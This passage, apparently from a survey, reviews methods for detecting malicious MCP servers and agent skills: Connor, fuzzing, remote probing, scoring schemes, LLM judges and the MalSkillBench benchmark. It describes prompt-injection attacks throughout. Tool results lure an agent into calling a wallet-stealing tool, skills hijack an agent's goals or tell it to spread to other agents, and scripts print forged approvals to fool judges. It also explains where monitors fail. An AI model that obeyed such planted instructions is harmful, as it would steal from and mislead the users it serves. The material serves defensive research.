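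Zhao and colleagues also noticed that mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it. Any malicious start-up code therefore runs before the scan finishes, which is a good reason to scan inside a sandbox. In Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, Weibo Zhao, one of the researchers, suggested a different check that compares a server's description with what its tool code does.

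### How Connor tests a server

Connor, the detector that Huang, Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, makes that comparison while the server runs. It first checks the command line that the host would use to launch the server, where an attacker can append, for example, a second command that gives an outsider control of the machine. Connor splits the line into its separate commands, marks risky elements using 425 patterns, and uses a language model to judge whether the line does more than install and start the server. If the model classifies the line as malicious, Connor stops before running anything.

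Next, a language model reads each tool's description and arguments and separates the tool's intended function from any instructions aimed at the agent. The test uses only the intended function as its standard. Otherwise, if a description told the agent to read the user's login keys first, reading them would look like part of the tool's job.

Connor then generates several user requests for each tool and gives them to a test agent in a simulated host. The host has 13 general tools modeled on Cursor's, including ones for running commands and reading files, so that an attack can misuse them as it would on a user's machine. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.0, which Huang, Zhao and colleagues chose because it had been the most susceptible to their attacks.

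After each step, Connor records the model's context, the tool calls and the function in the server's source code that each call runs. It uses this record to identify which code to analyse, and doesn't record system calls. From each function, it extracts the statements that depend on the arguments, contribute to the result or involve any of 533 sensitive operations, such as opening a network connection. A language model then summarises what the extracted code does.

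Finally, another prompt has the model compare the step with the tool's intended function, taking earlier steps into account. The model's verdict is to allow the step, warn a person about it or block it. A block ends the test and marks the server as malicious.

### A to-do list that steals a wallet

One of the malicious servers that Connor found on public marketplaces, mcp-server-todo, posed as a to-do list service. The published account describes what the server did but not Connor's verdict on each step, so the verdicts below are inferred from Connor's design. The user has asked what is on the list.

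| Step | What happens | Intended function | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent calls list_todos. The result reports a false system error and tells the agent to diagnose it by calling add_todo. | Show the user's tasks | Warn |
| 2 | The agent calls add_todo. Its code searches the machine for wallet.dat, a file that holds cryptocurrency keys, and sends the contents to the attacker. | Add a task | Block |

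Step 1 sends nothing off the machine, and its result could be mistaken for a badly worded error message. Step 2 falls much more clearly outside the tool's purpose, because adding a task doesn't require searching for wallets. The agent also had no reason to add a task, since the user had only asked to see the list.

Connor can detect the theft even if the sandbox contains no wallet, because it reads the code that add_todo triggers. A system call recorder would capture the search for a wallet, but it would capture the theft only if the sandbox contained a decoy wallet.dat.

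Connor judges each step only after it has finished. This is fine in a sandbox, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues also propose running Connor as a proxy on a user's own machine. There, the attacker would apparently have the wallet before Connor gave its verdict on step 2.

### Connor's results

The main test used 134 malicious servers (114 built by the team and 20 from other researchers) and 130 harmless servers from marketplaces. Connor's precision was 98.4 percent and its recall 91.1 percent, for an F1 of 94.6 percent. The table compares Connor with three scanners, using counts calculated from the published percentages. MCPScan, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is a different program from mcp-scan.

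| Detector | Malicious servers flagged (of 134) | Harmless servers flagged (of 130) | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 122 | 2 | 94.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 122 | 27 | 86.2 |
| MCPScan | 93 | 31 | 72.1 |
| mcp-scan | 78 | 51 | 59.3 |

AI-Infra-Guard caught as many malicious servers as Connor without running them. Connor did better only in raising fewer false alarms. mcp-scan did far better in this test than in the 120-server study, partly because Huang, Zhao and colleagues counted any security alert as a detection, whereas Zhao and colleagues ignored alerts about unrelated problems.

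Connor's recall also depended heavily on reading code. Without the code summaries, it caught only 38 of the 134 malicious servers, so its results are weak evidence that a server can be judged by its messages alone. Removing the check of start-up commands reduced detections by six, which matches the number of test servers with malicious start-up commands.

Connor's recall was much higher on the team's own malicious servers, where it caught 111 of 114, than on those from elsewhere, where it caught 11 of 20. Eight of the nine servers it missed from elsewhere had aims that the researchers had excluded from Connor's task, such as returning made-up stock prices, and Connor gave such behaviour a warning at most. The ninth hid an instruction in a tool description, but the test agent didn't follow it. Connor therefore caught 11 of the 12 servers from elsewhere whose attacks it was meant to detect.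 The team's own servers may also have been easier to catch because the researchers had used the same 114 to choose the most susceptible test agent.

One of the two false alarms involved a music downloader that would fetch a file from any address. In the other, an image tool returned nothing, and the agent tried to download the images from the command line. Connor flagged this as a possible attack, although the agent had improvised the download.

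Huang, Zhao and colleagues then ran Connor on 1,672 other marketplace servers. Two of the nine it flagged, mcp-server-todo and mcp-pdftool-plus, were malicious. The PDF reader in mcp-pdftool-plus decoded a hidden command that gave an attacker control of the machine. Some of the seven false alarms again came from agents improvising after a tool failed. In one case, a tool was supposed to preview code changes without modifying files, but the code was missing, so the agent created test files. Other false alarms involved tools that run arbitrary code or outside programs, whose behaviour Connor couldn't check against a stated purpose.

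Connor wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 200 harmless servers. AI-Infra-Guard and MCPScan found the same two malicious servers, but their users would have had to review 165 and 577 alerts, respectively. Nobody knows how many malicious servers all the detectors missed.

These servers were also unusually easy to test. Only 1,802 of the 13,526 valid servers the researchers collected met their requirement of running without further configuration. If a server needs an account or a database, someone has to set that up before testing. Connor also generates requests for one tool at a time, so it can miss an attack that requires a user to call several tools in a particular order.

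### Sending hostile inputs

A tester can avoid the cost and unpredictability of an agent by having a program call the tools. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, which runs a server in a Docker container and sends it generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The inputs include file paths that lead out of the permitted folder, as well as shell commands. An eBPF monitor records the resulting system calls, file activity and network connections. Fixed rules translate these records into capabilities, such as running commands or writing files, and add up the capabilities into a risk score.

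The researchers tested the tool on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its dynamic analysis flagged all nine, while its static analysis flagged only the two written in Python because it can't read JavaScript source code.

The scores suggest that the dynamic part didn't detect the flaws themselves. Five of the seven JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7, although their problems ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages and a name that imitated another package. The other two scored 62.3 and 65.3. Much of the score may come from what any JavaScript server does when it starts and answers calls. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard didn't test any harmless servers, so the tool's false-positive rate is unknown.

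Even an accurate list of a tool server's capabilities would not prove that the server is malicious. Fuzzing also runs without an agent, so it cannot show whether an agent would obey instructions in tool descriptions or results. It is better suited to finding careless code, such as a tool that passes its input straight to the command line.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, give fuzzing a more specific target. Their system, MCP-FSD, infers which files each tool should be able to reach and plants a fake credential outside that area. It then compares three runs:

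- a hostile input without file restrictions, which should return the credential if the tool is vulnerable
- an ordinary input with restrictions, which should still work
- the same hostile input with restrictions, which should no longer return the credential

The second run checks that the restrictions are not so strict that they break the tool. The researchers confirmed 150 cases across the servers they tested. For example, in a server for the version-control program Git, one call could add a file from outside the project to the next set of changes, and a second call to display those changes then returned the file's contents.

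These were vulnerabilities that an outsider could exploit, not payloads the servers' authors had planted. The test checks the server's reply for the credential, but someone who built a server to steal credentials would have no reason to make it send them back to the user. To test for malicious servers, a tester could reuse the planted credential and the inferred boundaries, but would also have to record file access and outgoing traffic.

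Many servers never reach this stage because they don't start. In Huang, Tang and colleagues' collection of 7,222 local open-source servers, 86 percent of the Python servers started automatically, compared with 73 percent for Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and 12 percent for Rust.

### When only the replies are visible

All these methods need a copy of the server's program, which a remote server's operator may not provide. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16 percent) offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code. Some servers also require a password or access key before a tester can connect.

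The tester can still observe everything that happens on the agent's side. If a remote tool returns an instruction to open a login key, the tester can read it in the reply, and the sandbox can record whether the agent follows it. The tester can also see what data the agent sends to the server.

A tester can't see what a remote server does with the data it receives. An agent might send a private letter to a remote translation tool and receive a good translation, but the reply would be the same whether the operator deleted the letter, stored it or passed it to someone else. Taint tracking can follow the letter only as far as the connection. A tester could include a decoy credential in the letter and watch for attempts to use it, but the absence of any attempt would prove little, since a thief might wait or never try it.

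Without the server's system calls, a tester loses evidence that messages often can't replace. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both system calls and messages in 4,047 agent sessions, including sessions with 31 real MCP servers that they had altered to simulate tampering. Some attacks showed up well in the system calls but poorly in the messages, and for others the reverse was true.

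Testers can draw limited inferences from the content, size and timing of replies. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 remote servers this way. When Padilla added a database command to a search request, one server's reply became much larger, which indicated that the database had executed the command. Another server took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of 0.3 when asked to fetch an internal address that can hold cloud credentials. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address. But a connection attempt that timed out would also cause a delay, so the timing alone doesn't show that the credentials were accessible.

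Both examples are again vulnerabilities. A server that secretly copies its users' data can return replies of normal size at normal speed. Padilla also had to limit his tests to avoid harming other people's systems. He doesn't report how often his automated checks were right.

Servers can also return false answers. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) simulated servers that gave genuine replies at first and later tampered with them, for example by returning real financial data for the wrong company. A defence that learned from the genuine replies and checked later ones reduced the average success rate of all the paper's attacks from 69.5 to 42.7 percent. A tester can detect false answers more reliably by asking questions with known answers, but a server could answer those correctly and falsify others.

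A remote test also covers only the code the operator was running at the time, and the server may be unreachable for a second test. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on 21 July 2026, and 193 of them were unreachable three days later.

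## Turning a recorded run into a verdict

Even a complete trace is rarely enough to tell whether a skill is malicious, because harmless skills do most of what malicious ones do. The published skill research-lookup reads an access key from the machine and sends it to an outside server. A credential thief would do the same, but this key is for OpenRouter, an online service for using language models, and the server is OpenRouter's. The skill's instructions also include a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. The malicious ClawHavoc skills contained similar instructions, but here the script is a vendor's documented installer.

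Such behaviour is common. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half the skills could run shell commands, 31 percent could use the network and 13 percent could access credentials. The researchers' scanner rated only 338 skills (5.4 percent) as malicious or suspicious, fewer than the 397 that could both access credentials and use the network. For a smaller group of skills, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it used the shell and read environment variables every time. The rates come from a scanner built by the lead researchers' company, and no outside party has evaluated it.

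### Three standards of proof

A tester needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to judge a skill malicious. Some detectors require a forbidden data flow, some require a completed effect that the skill caused, and others require only a malicious instruction that the test agent refused to carry out.

SkillDetonate looks for forbidden flows, such as a marked secret reaching an unapproved server. The same records and tester's lists always produce the same verdict, and no model is needed to infer the author's intent. The evidence includes a file, a process and a destination, so it is specific enough to dispute. But the tester makes most of the judgements when writing the lists, and a skill can do harm without a forbidden flow, for example by recommending a fraudulent investment.

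SkillSentry flags a skill only if it caused a completed effect that the advertised task doesn't need. This rule covers more kinds of harm, including deleted files, and such an effect is hard for the skill's author to explain away. However, failed attempts don't count. If a skill tries to upload the user's login keys while the attacker's server is offline, its purpose is fairly clear, but the upload never finishes. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also counts only violations that the agent carried out. That suits a study of how often agents do harm, but it is less suited to deciding whether a skill's author intended harm.

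Runtime Skill Audit requires the least evidence to call a skill malicious. Its four verdicts are "benign executed", "harmful executed", "harmful blocked" and "uncertain". It counts a skill as malicious under "harmful blocked" even though the agent refused to continue.

Lan and Xiao illustrate this with report-brief-sync, a skill that claims to tidy up reports. The test agent received an ordinary request to follow the documented workflow, and it read the skill's scripts before running them. One script checks the report for words such as "continuity" or "archive", then assembles the location of the agent's login file from fragments and prepares to send data to a remote address, also assembled from fragments. The agent refused to run the script, and the trace contains no network request.

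Most of SkillDetonate's misses happened because the agent read a malicious instruction and didn't follow it, and accepting refusals helps with this problem. But in this case, all the evidence about the payload came from the agent reading the code. The run gave the agent a reason to open the right file, but a static reviewer could have opened it too. A disguise good enough to fool a reviewer might therefore also fool the agent, and an agent that misunderstands a harmless script can produce a false "harmful blocked" verdict. Lan and Xiao don't say how many of their 44 detections were refusals, so it is unclear how much of their 88 percent recall depended on a payload running.

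The same run of report-brief-sync would raise no alarm under SkillDetonate's rules, SkillSentry would probably leave it unresolved, and Runtime Skill Audit classifies it as malicious. A tester could settle the disagreement by running the script without an agent, on a report containing the word "archive" and with a decoy login file in place. If the script uploads the decoy, the tester has observed a completed effect and no longer needs to rely on the agent's reading.

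If such a follow-up isn't practical, the response can depend on how strong the evidence is. A completed theft justifies removing a skill, while a refusal might justify only holding it until a person has read the script. ClawHub already takes this approach with findings from SkillSpector, which reads skills without running them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes these findings as advisory signals that don't block installation by themselves.

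### Scoring different kinds of evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues combine all these kinds of evidence in one score. Their hybrid detector uses static rules, a sandbox run and a group of language models. Because their test agent is told to skip harmful steps, much of the most serious evidence consists of instructions that it declined to follow.

Fixed rules first search the run's records for suspicious patterns. They group related events, so downloading a file, making it executable and running it count as one pattern. They don't flag missing software packages or warnings about attacks in a skill's documentation. Each pattern gets a base score of 40 for low severity, 70 for medium or 100 for high.

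The detector then multiplies the base score by a factor for the quality of the evidence and, for some types, applies an upper or lower limit. The last three columns below show the results. The detector also applies a further cap to some weak kinds of pattern.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit | Low severity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-related statement not traced to the skill | 0.45 | at most 25 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
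| Weak supporting sign, not seen in the run | 0.50 | at most 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Unexecuted intent with little support | 0.55 | at most 30 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Intent traced to a specific command, path or piece of code | 0.70 | none | 28 | 49 | 70 |
| Dangerous instruction found in the skill and blocked | 0.85 | at least 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Action observed in the run | 1.00 | none | 40 | 70 | 100 |
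| Observed action confirmed by several independent records | 1.15 | none | 46 | 80.5 | 100 |

The detector combines the patterns with this formula:

score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence point to the skill. There is no bonus if the run recorded a malicious action taking place. The strongest pattern counts in full, so a long list of minor findings can't dilute it. Each other pattern adds only a tenth of its value, so it is hard for minor findings to add up to a high score.

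Suppose a skill tells the agent to send the user's login keys to a stranger's server. The test agent skips the step and records the command. This is a high-severity instruction that the agent blocked, so it scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. The skill also contains a script that encodes files in an unusual way. This is a medium-severity pattern traced to specific code, so it scores 70 × 0.70 = 49, and a tenth of that is added to the first score. If the evidence earns a bonus of 5, the total is 85 + 4.9 + 5 = 94.9, which is above the malicious-rating threshold of 35.

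Truong-Le and colleagues describe the score as a summary of the evidence, not a calibrated probability, so it doesn't mean that the skill is 94.9 percent likely to be malicious. They didn't test how other multipliers, limits or bonuses would change the results.

Under the published rules, every blocked dangerous instruction scores exactly 85 regardless of severity, which may be unintended. No base score can exceed 85 after multiplication by 0.85, and the lower limit raises anything smaller to 85. A blocked dangerous instruction also outscores a medium-severity action that actually took place. That ordering makes some sense in a sandbox that tries to prevent the worst actions, but it makes the score depend heavily on whether an instruction is classified as dangerous.

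### How the language models reach a verdict

The language models then receive the score, the static findings and the skill's files. A planner model divides the investigation into tasks for several smaller models, which can look up security guidance and reports of known malicious skills. An evaluator model weighs their findings, decides whether the skill is malicious and gives a final score. It must cite lines in the skill's files or entries in the run's records. If three rounds of investigation don't settle the case, a person takes over, although this never happened in the test.

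A high score from the run can end the investigation early. The only reason given for the verdict on a malicious skill called evm-blockchain-monitor is that its run scored 100, above the threshold of 35.

The evaluator can still declare a harmless skill malicious when its run scores low. The run of research-lookup scored 27.5, the formula's result for two weak patterns at their limit of 25 and no bonus. The investigation produced contradictory findings about the download command, classifying it as a harmless setup instruction with 100 percent confidence and as remote code execution with 92 percent confidence. Another finding classified sending the OpenRouter key to OpenRouter as data theft. The evaluator declared the skill malicious with a final score of 92.

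Li and colleagues guard against this kind of error by letting their final review clear a skill but requiring evidence from a run before it can judge one malicious. If Truong-Le and colleagues had adopted the same rule, research-lookup would have passed. But they might also have missed some malicious skills, because their evaluator caught five more when static findings were added to the same saved run records.

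### The test on 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues developed the detector on 560 skills and tested it on another 140, of which 80 were malicious and 60 supposedly harmless. They gave the same group of language models different combinations of evidence. They then compared the complete system with existing scanners, including YARA, a general tool for matching patterns in files, and OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's scanner for open-source packages.

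| Detector | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Harmless flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and run records | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content, static findings and run records | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Cisco scanner, default | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
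| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |

F1 is a generous measure here because most of the skills were malicious. A detector that flagged all 140 skills would score 0.73, higher than the models scored from the content alone and higher than every outside scanner except Cisco's default version. The false alarms are more informative. At the rates measured in the test, in a marketplace with 80 malicious skills per 1,000, the complete system would raise about 68 correct alarms and 77 false ones, while Cisco's default scanner would raise about 73 correct alarms and 506 false ones. The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the complete system's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent.

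Adding static findings to the content cut the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 28. The static layer uses rules from YARA collections and OSS-Detect-Backdoor, neither of which was written for agent skills. On this test, both tools raised more alerts per skill, on average, for harmless skills than for malicious ones. The models may have taken a lack of serious alerts as a sign that a skill was safe. When the models also had the run records, adding static findings helped them catch five more skills without losing any, although that gain could still be chance.

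The run records clearly improved the results, but it is less clear that running the code was the reason. The test agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read each skill, decided which instructions were unsafe and recorded why it skipped them. An evaluator running on Qwen3.5 122B then received these opinions, so part of the improvement may come from a second model having read the skill. Truong-Le and colleagues could have separated the two effects by asking Opus to review the same files without running anything.

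The comparison with Cisco's scanner is also uneven. The scanner's language-model version used Qwen3:8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The complete system used a model about 15 times as large for planning and the final decision, and Opus in the sandbox. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this comparison whether the design or the models reduced the false alarms. The tests that varied the evidence are more informative about the design because the same models made the decision each time.

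The test also left out some of the scanner's methods for avoiding false alarms. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation describes a meta-analyser, in which a language model reviews the other findings and removes likely mistakes, and a consensus mode, which repeats the language-model analysis and keeps only findings that appear in most runs. Cisco recommends combining the meta-analyser with the language-model option, but the configuration that Truong-Le and colleagues describe doesn't include the meta-analyser. They also counted a skill as malicious if the default scanner raised even one alert, because that threshold worked best on the 560 development skills. An early version of the tool on PyPI, a public collection of Python packages, had an option that rejected a skill only for high or critical findings. A stricter threshold like this would probably have reduced both false alarms and recall.

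The default scanner's false-positive rate was 55 percent in this test. It was 30 and 13 percent on the two mixed collections that Li and colleagues used, and Ji and colleagues measured 2 percent on harmless skills in their original form. These differences are too large to be chance and show that a false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless skills testers choose and which alerts they count.

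Some of the skills labelled harmless may also have been malicious. Two-thirds of the supposedly harmless skills in the full collection came from a curated public list, and Truong-Le and colleagues assumed these were safe without checking them. If the list contained malicious skills, some of the false alarms may have been correct, and any malicious skills on the list that the detector missed would make its recall lower than reported. The researchers removed exact copies from the two halves of their collection but not close variants, so the test may also have included skills much like those used to develop the rules. Attackers often publish many versions of one skill, so this overlap could have given the detector a real advantage in the test.

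### Language models as judges of traces

Runtime Skill Audit, SkillSentry and the detector by Truong-Le and colleagues all use a language model to interpret the evidence. Models can identify an unfamiliar service as relevant to a task, a judgement that is hard to write as a fixed rule, but their accuracy varies widely.

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested five judges on 5,219 agent traces. The traces came from four collections about unsafe agent behaviour, not specifically malicious skills. Each judge rated the risk from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Their instructions stressed that an agent can encounter an attack without following it. GLM-5.2, the most accurate judge that wrote explanations, caught only 64 percent of the unsafe traces, but 92 percent of the traces it flagged were unsafe, averaged over the four collections. JEV, which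 returns fixed types of answer without an explanation, caught 79 percent of the unsafe traces, and 77 percent of those it flagged were unsafe.

Both judges did worst on the largest collection, which concerns sensitive data spreading between MCP servers. GLM-5.2 caught 31 percent of the unsafe traces there. JEV caught 69 percent, but almost half its alarms were false. Taint tracking seems better suited to this task, since software can follow a marked credential through a long trace without relying on a model to spot it. Both judges were also less accurate on traces of more than 16 steps than on those of 5 to 8, but length may not be the cause, because most of the long traces probably came from the sensitive-data collection.

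Some judges often returned no usable verdict. On one collection of 500 traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid verdict for only 151, though 99 percent of those were correct. A tester who treated missing verdicts as approvals would let many malicious skills through.

Other judges err in the opposite direction from GLM-5.2. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human reviewers. For agents that used stored memories, the model missed only 2 of 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. Testers therefore have to measure the particular judge they use on traces that people have already labelled, because no single correction for strictness or leniency would suit every model.

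A judge's confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *SkillScreen* (2026), models read each skill's files and gave both a yes-or-no verdict and a probability that the skill was malicious. For Grok 4.3, the two disagreed on about one in eight skills (242 of 1,947). Verdicts can also change between scans. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 16 percent of the verdicts changed. Most of the changes affected skills near a threshold, but two skills first rated harmless were flagged the second time. Rescanning also repeats the sandbox run, so the judge may not be responsible for all of this variation.

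Fixed checks are usually better than a language model for establishing what happened. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two at deciding whether agents had completed ordinary computer tasks. Code that inspected the final state of the software agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that examined the recorded actions and screenshots agreed on 95. The same should apply to security tests, where code can check whether a file still exists or a decoy credential left the machine.

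*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses fixed checks for violations that are directly visible in the tool calls, their results or the state of the machine, and uses a language model only for cases that require interpretation. The model receives the user's request and the recorded actions, but not the skill's text or the agent's hidden reasoning, so alarming language in a skill can't influence the verdict. A tester looking for malicious skills would still have to give the model a description of what the skill advertises, because the request and actions alone don't show that research-lookup needs its key.

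The judge may also read text that an attacker wrote. A malicious script could falsely print that the user had approved an upload, and that text would appear in the trace alongside genuine events. SkillScreen's instructions label the skill's content as untrusted, and a tester can do the same for everything a skill prints. The judge should use only the tester's own copy of the request to determine what the user approved.

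## Which kinds of malicious behaviour leave evidence

Some payloads never run during a test, and those that do differ greatly in how much evidence they leave. A judge can assess only that evidence. A skill that steals a login key has to open the key file and send its contents somewhere, and both steps appear in the system calls. A skill that makes an agent play down a product's faults may change only a few words of the agent's answer.

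*MalSkillBench*, a June 2026 benchmark by Guo, Zeng and colleagues, sorts malicious skills into 15 behaviours. Nine of them harm the machine or its data. An attacker can deliver these through code, written instructions, or a mixed attack in which the agent follows instructions to prepare something that a script then uses. The other six change how the agent behaves, and the benchmark delivers them only through written instructions.

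The first column below comes from the benchmark. The other two are inferences from what each recording method captures. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives an agent.

| Behaviour | Where it shows | Can a tester tell it from legitimate use? |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (sending data out) | File access, then network traffic | Usually, if labelled data reaches a server the task doesn't need |
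| Credential theft | Access to a decoy credential, then a transfer | Usually, unless the task needs that credential |
| Remote code execution (downloading code and running it once) | A download, then a new process | Sometimes, but many installers do the same |
| Malware delivery (installing a harmful program) | A download, a new file and a new process | Only by examining the program |
| Persistence (arranging to run again later) | Changes to start-up files, job schedules or agent settings | Usually, because few tasks need it |
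| Reverse shell (giving an outsider a command line) | A command-line process connected to an outside address | Nearly always |
| Ransomware | Changes to many files in a short time | Usually, though encryption tools also rewrite files |
| Resource abuse (such as cryptocurrency mining) | Long-running processes, processor load and network traffic | Sometimes, but data analysis can also be demanding |
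| Privilege escalation (gaining extra rights) | Changes to permissions, or commands with administrator rights | Sometimes, but installers often need these rights |
| Role hijacking | The agent's messages | Sometimes, but harmless skills also assign roles |
| Safety bypass | Messages, and actions the agent would otherwise refuse | Usually, if the agent refuses the same request without the skill |
| Instruction override | Departures from the user's request | Sometimes, but every skill is meant to direct the agent |
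| System prompt leak | Text from the prompt in an answer or in traffic | Usually, if the prompt contains a unique marker |
| Goal hijacking | Messages and actions that don't serve the request | Sometimes, but the new goal may overlap with the user's |
| Content manipulation (biased or false output) | The final answer | Rarely, unless the tester knows the right answer |

### Effects on the machine

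Ji and colleagues argue that a successful attack must produce effects at the boundary between programs and the operating system. For example, delivering malware requires creating or starting a program. The first nine behaviours in the table produce such effects however the attacker delivers them. If a sentence in SKILL.md persuades the agent to open a login key with its own tools, the system calls still show the access.

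The usual tools can miss part of what malicious code does. For example, cryptocurrency mining mainly uses processor time, which system call lists and file comparisons don't measure directly, so a tester who wants to detect it should also record processor load.

A bigger problem is that most of these effects also occur in ordinary use. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills and recorded a package manager or installer for 1,105 (18 percent) and commands that change privileges or the system for 617 (10 percent). Most of the runs had no control, so the agent itself may have been responsible for some of these. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 skills in a marketplace are malicious and all 80 run an installer. A rule that flagged every installer would raise 80 correct alarms and about 160 false ones.

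Persistence seems to be much rarer. When Pandey and colleagues read the same skills' files, they flagged a persistence mechanism in only 46, which they regard as a lower limit. A changed start-up file is therefore stronger evidence than an installer, though both are easy to record. But a tester who compared only the operating system's own start-up files would miss the persistence mechanism in project-init, a real skill that Guo and colleagues examined. It adds a command to Claude Code's settings that downloads and runs the attacker's code at the start of every session.

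Some harm depends on the route data takes. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that sends every request through a proxy server whose address and password are hardcoded. The proxy's operator can see where the requests go and read any that are not encrypted. A network capture would show the proxy's address, but the tester would still have to find out who runs it and why the skill uses it.

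### False answers and redirected goals

Content manipulation is the hardest of the 15 behaviours to detect from a run, because a slanted answer may be its only effect. The verifier in Li and colleagues' SkillSentry requires a completed tool action or a change of state, so it could not confirm an attack in which the agent only gave the user bad advice. If the agent saved the advice to a file, the file would differ from the one in the control run, but files from two honest runs would usually differ too.

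Tasks with known answers help here, as they do with tool servers that return false data. For a skill that compares products, the tester could write reviews in which one product is clearly better, then swap the product names and run the task again. If the agent recommends the same brand both times, but only when the skill is installed, the preference probably comes from the skill. However, the tester has to guess the subject of the bias, because a skill that misleads users about a single company would pass every test that didn't mention that company. Bias also isn't always malicious, since a shop's own skill might openly favour what the shop sells.

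Goal hijacking is easier to detect when the agent has to take unusual actions to pursue the new goal. Two real skills in the benchmark, moltbookagent and publish-dist, present the agent as an autonomous being with its own mission. A helper script rewrites the prompt to include instructions for the agent to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the mission to them. Any attempt to contact other agents should appear in the network traffic, and comparing files would show the new prompt if the script saved it. These skills also show that an attacker can change an agent's goals through code, although the benchmark's scheme assigns goal hijacking only to written instructions.

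Subtle redirection might involve no unusual actions. If a travel skill steered users toward one airline but still booked valid trips, every step would serve the user's request. Comparing repeated runs with and without the skill could reveal the preference, but not whether the skill's author had a legitimate reason for it.

Another real skill, autonomous-mobile-builder, instructs the agent to only run commands and not explain what it is doing. A tester would lose the agent's explanations but could still see from the system calls what the commands did.

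### Recommendations of an attacker's package

*Trust Me, Import This* describes skills that bias a coding agent toward recommending an attacker's package during ordinary programming work. The agent may write working code and do nothing suspicious in the sandbox, because the damage begins only when someone installs the package. Even if the agent installs it during the test, the download looks like any other from a public registry.

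The tester can treat package names as evidence by listing every package that the agent imports, recommends or installs, and comparing the list with those from control runs without the skill. If an unfamiliar package appears only when the skill is present, the tester can look up its publisher and run the package in a separate sandbox. Many harmless skills also lead the agent to favour particular packages, so a difference between the lists is only a reason to investigate.

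Pandey and colleagues check whether each package, code repository and account named in a skill can be found. They point out that a lookalike package would pass this check if an attacker had registered it.

### Harm that requires several skills

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can split a harmful aim among several skills that each look harmless, so the harm appears only when an agent uses them together.

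Tests that enable one skill at a time miss harm that arises only when skills are combined. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 100 skills form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An organisation can test the set of skills its staff use. A marketplace could start with skills that share a publisher or that users often install together.

If a combination of skills causes harm, the tester can repeat the run with one skill removed at a time to find which ones are necessary. This still may not identify an attacker, since two honest authors can write skills that work badly together. If the harm is a misleading answer, the tester again needs to know the right answer.

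### How MalSkillBench makes and checks its samples

The benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which Guo and colleagues generated 3,214. For each of these, they chose one of 108 combinations of behaviour, delivery route and way of placing the payload in the skill. They then gave a language model a harmless skill to use as a disguise and examples of similar attacks, drawn from 3,026 malicious Python packages and about 21,000 prompt-injection texts. The model wrote the malicious skill and listed signs that would show the payload at work, such as a server address or a file path.

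The coding agent OpenCode then ran the skill in a Docker container for up to six minutes, with a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring tools recorded system calls and file events. Fixed rules searched the records for the listed signs, and a second language model judged whether the expected behaviours had occurred. A sample passed if the rules found a sign of at least one expected behaviour or if the judge was at least 70 percent confident that one had occurred. The first model received an explanation of each failure and could rewrite the skill up to three times.

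The checks used system calls for code injection and mixed attacks, but only the agent's written output for prompt injection. A prompt injection sample also passed if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused to follow it. Truong-Le and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a refusal doesn't show that the behaviour occurred. The benchmark's samples are described as "runtime-verified", but an unknown number of the prompt injections did no harm in the test.

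Prompt injection leaves traces in the system calls when it makes an agent act on the machine. For example, an agent that encrypts a user's files on written instructions makes much the same system calls as a script that encrypts them. Guo and colleagues justify relying on the agent's output by saying that prompt injection leaves no trace in the system calls. This is fair for a changed role or a biased answer but wrong for the nine behaviours that affect the machine, so the checks for those samples ignored some of the best evidence available.

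Two researchers also reviewed 300 of the generated skills, 100 for each delivery route, and agreed that all of them were malicious and correctly labelled. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, but a skill can be malicious without having done harm in its test run.

### Yields by behaviour

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The table gives the percentage that passed for each behaviour and delivery route.

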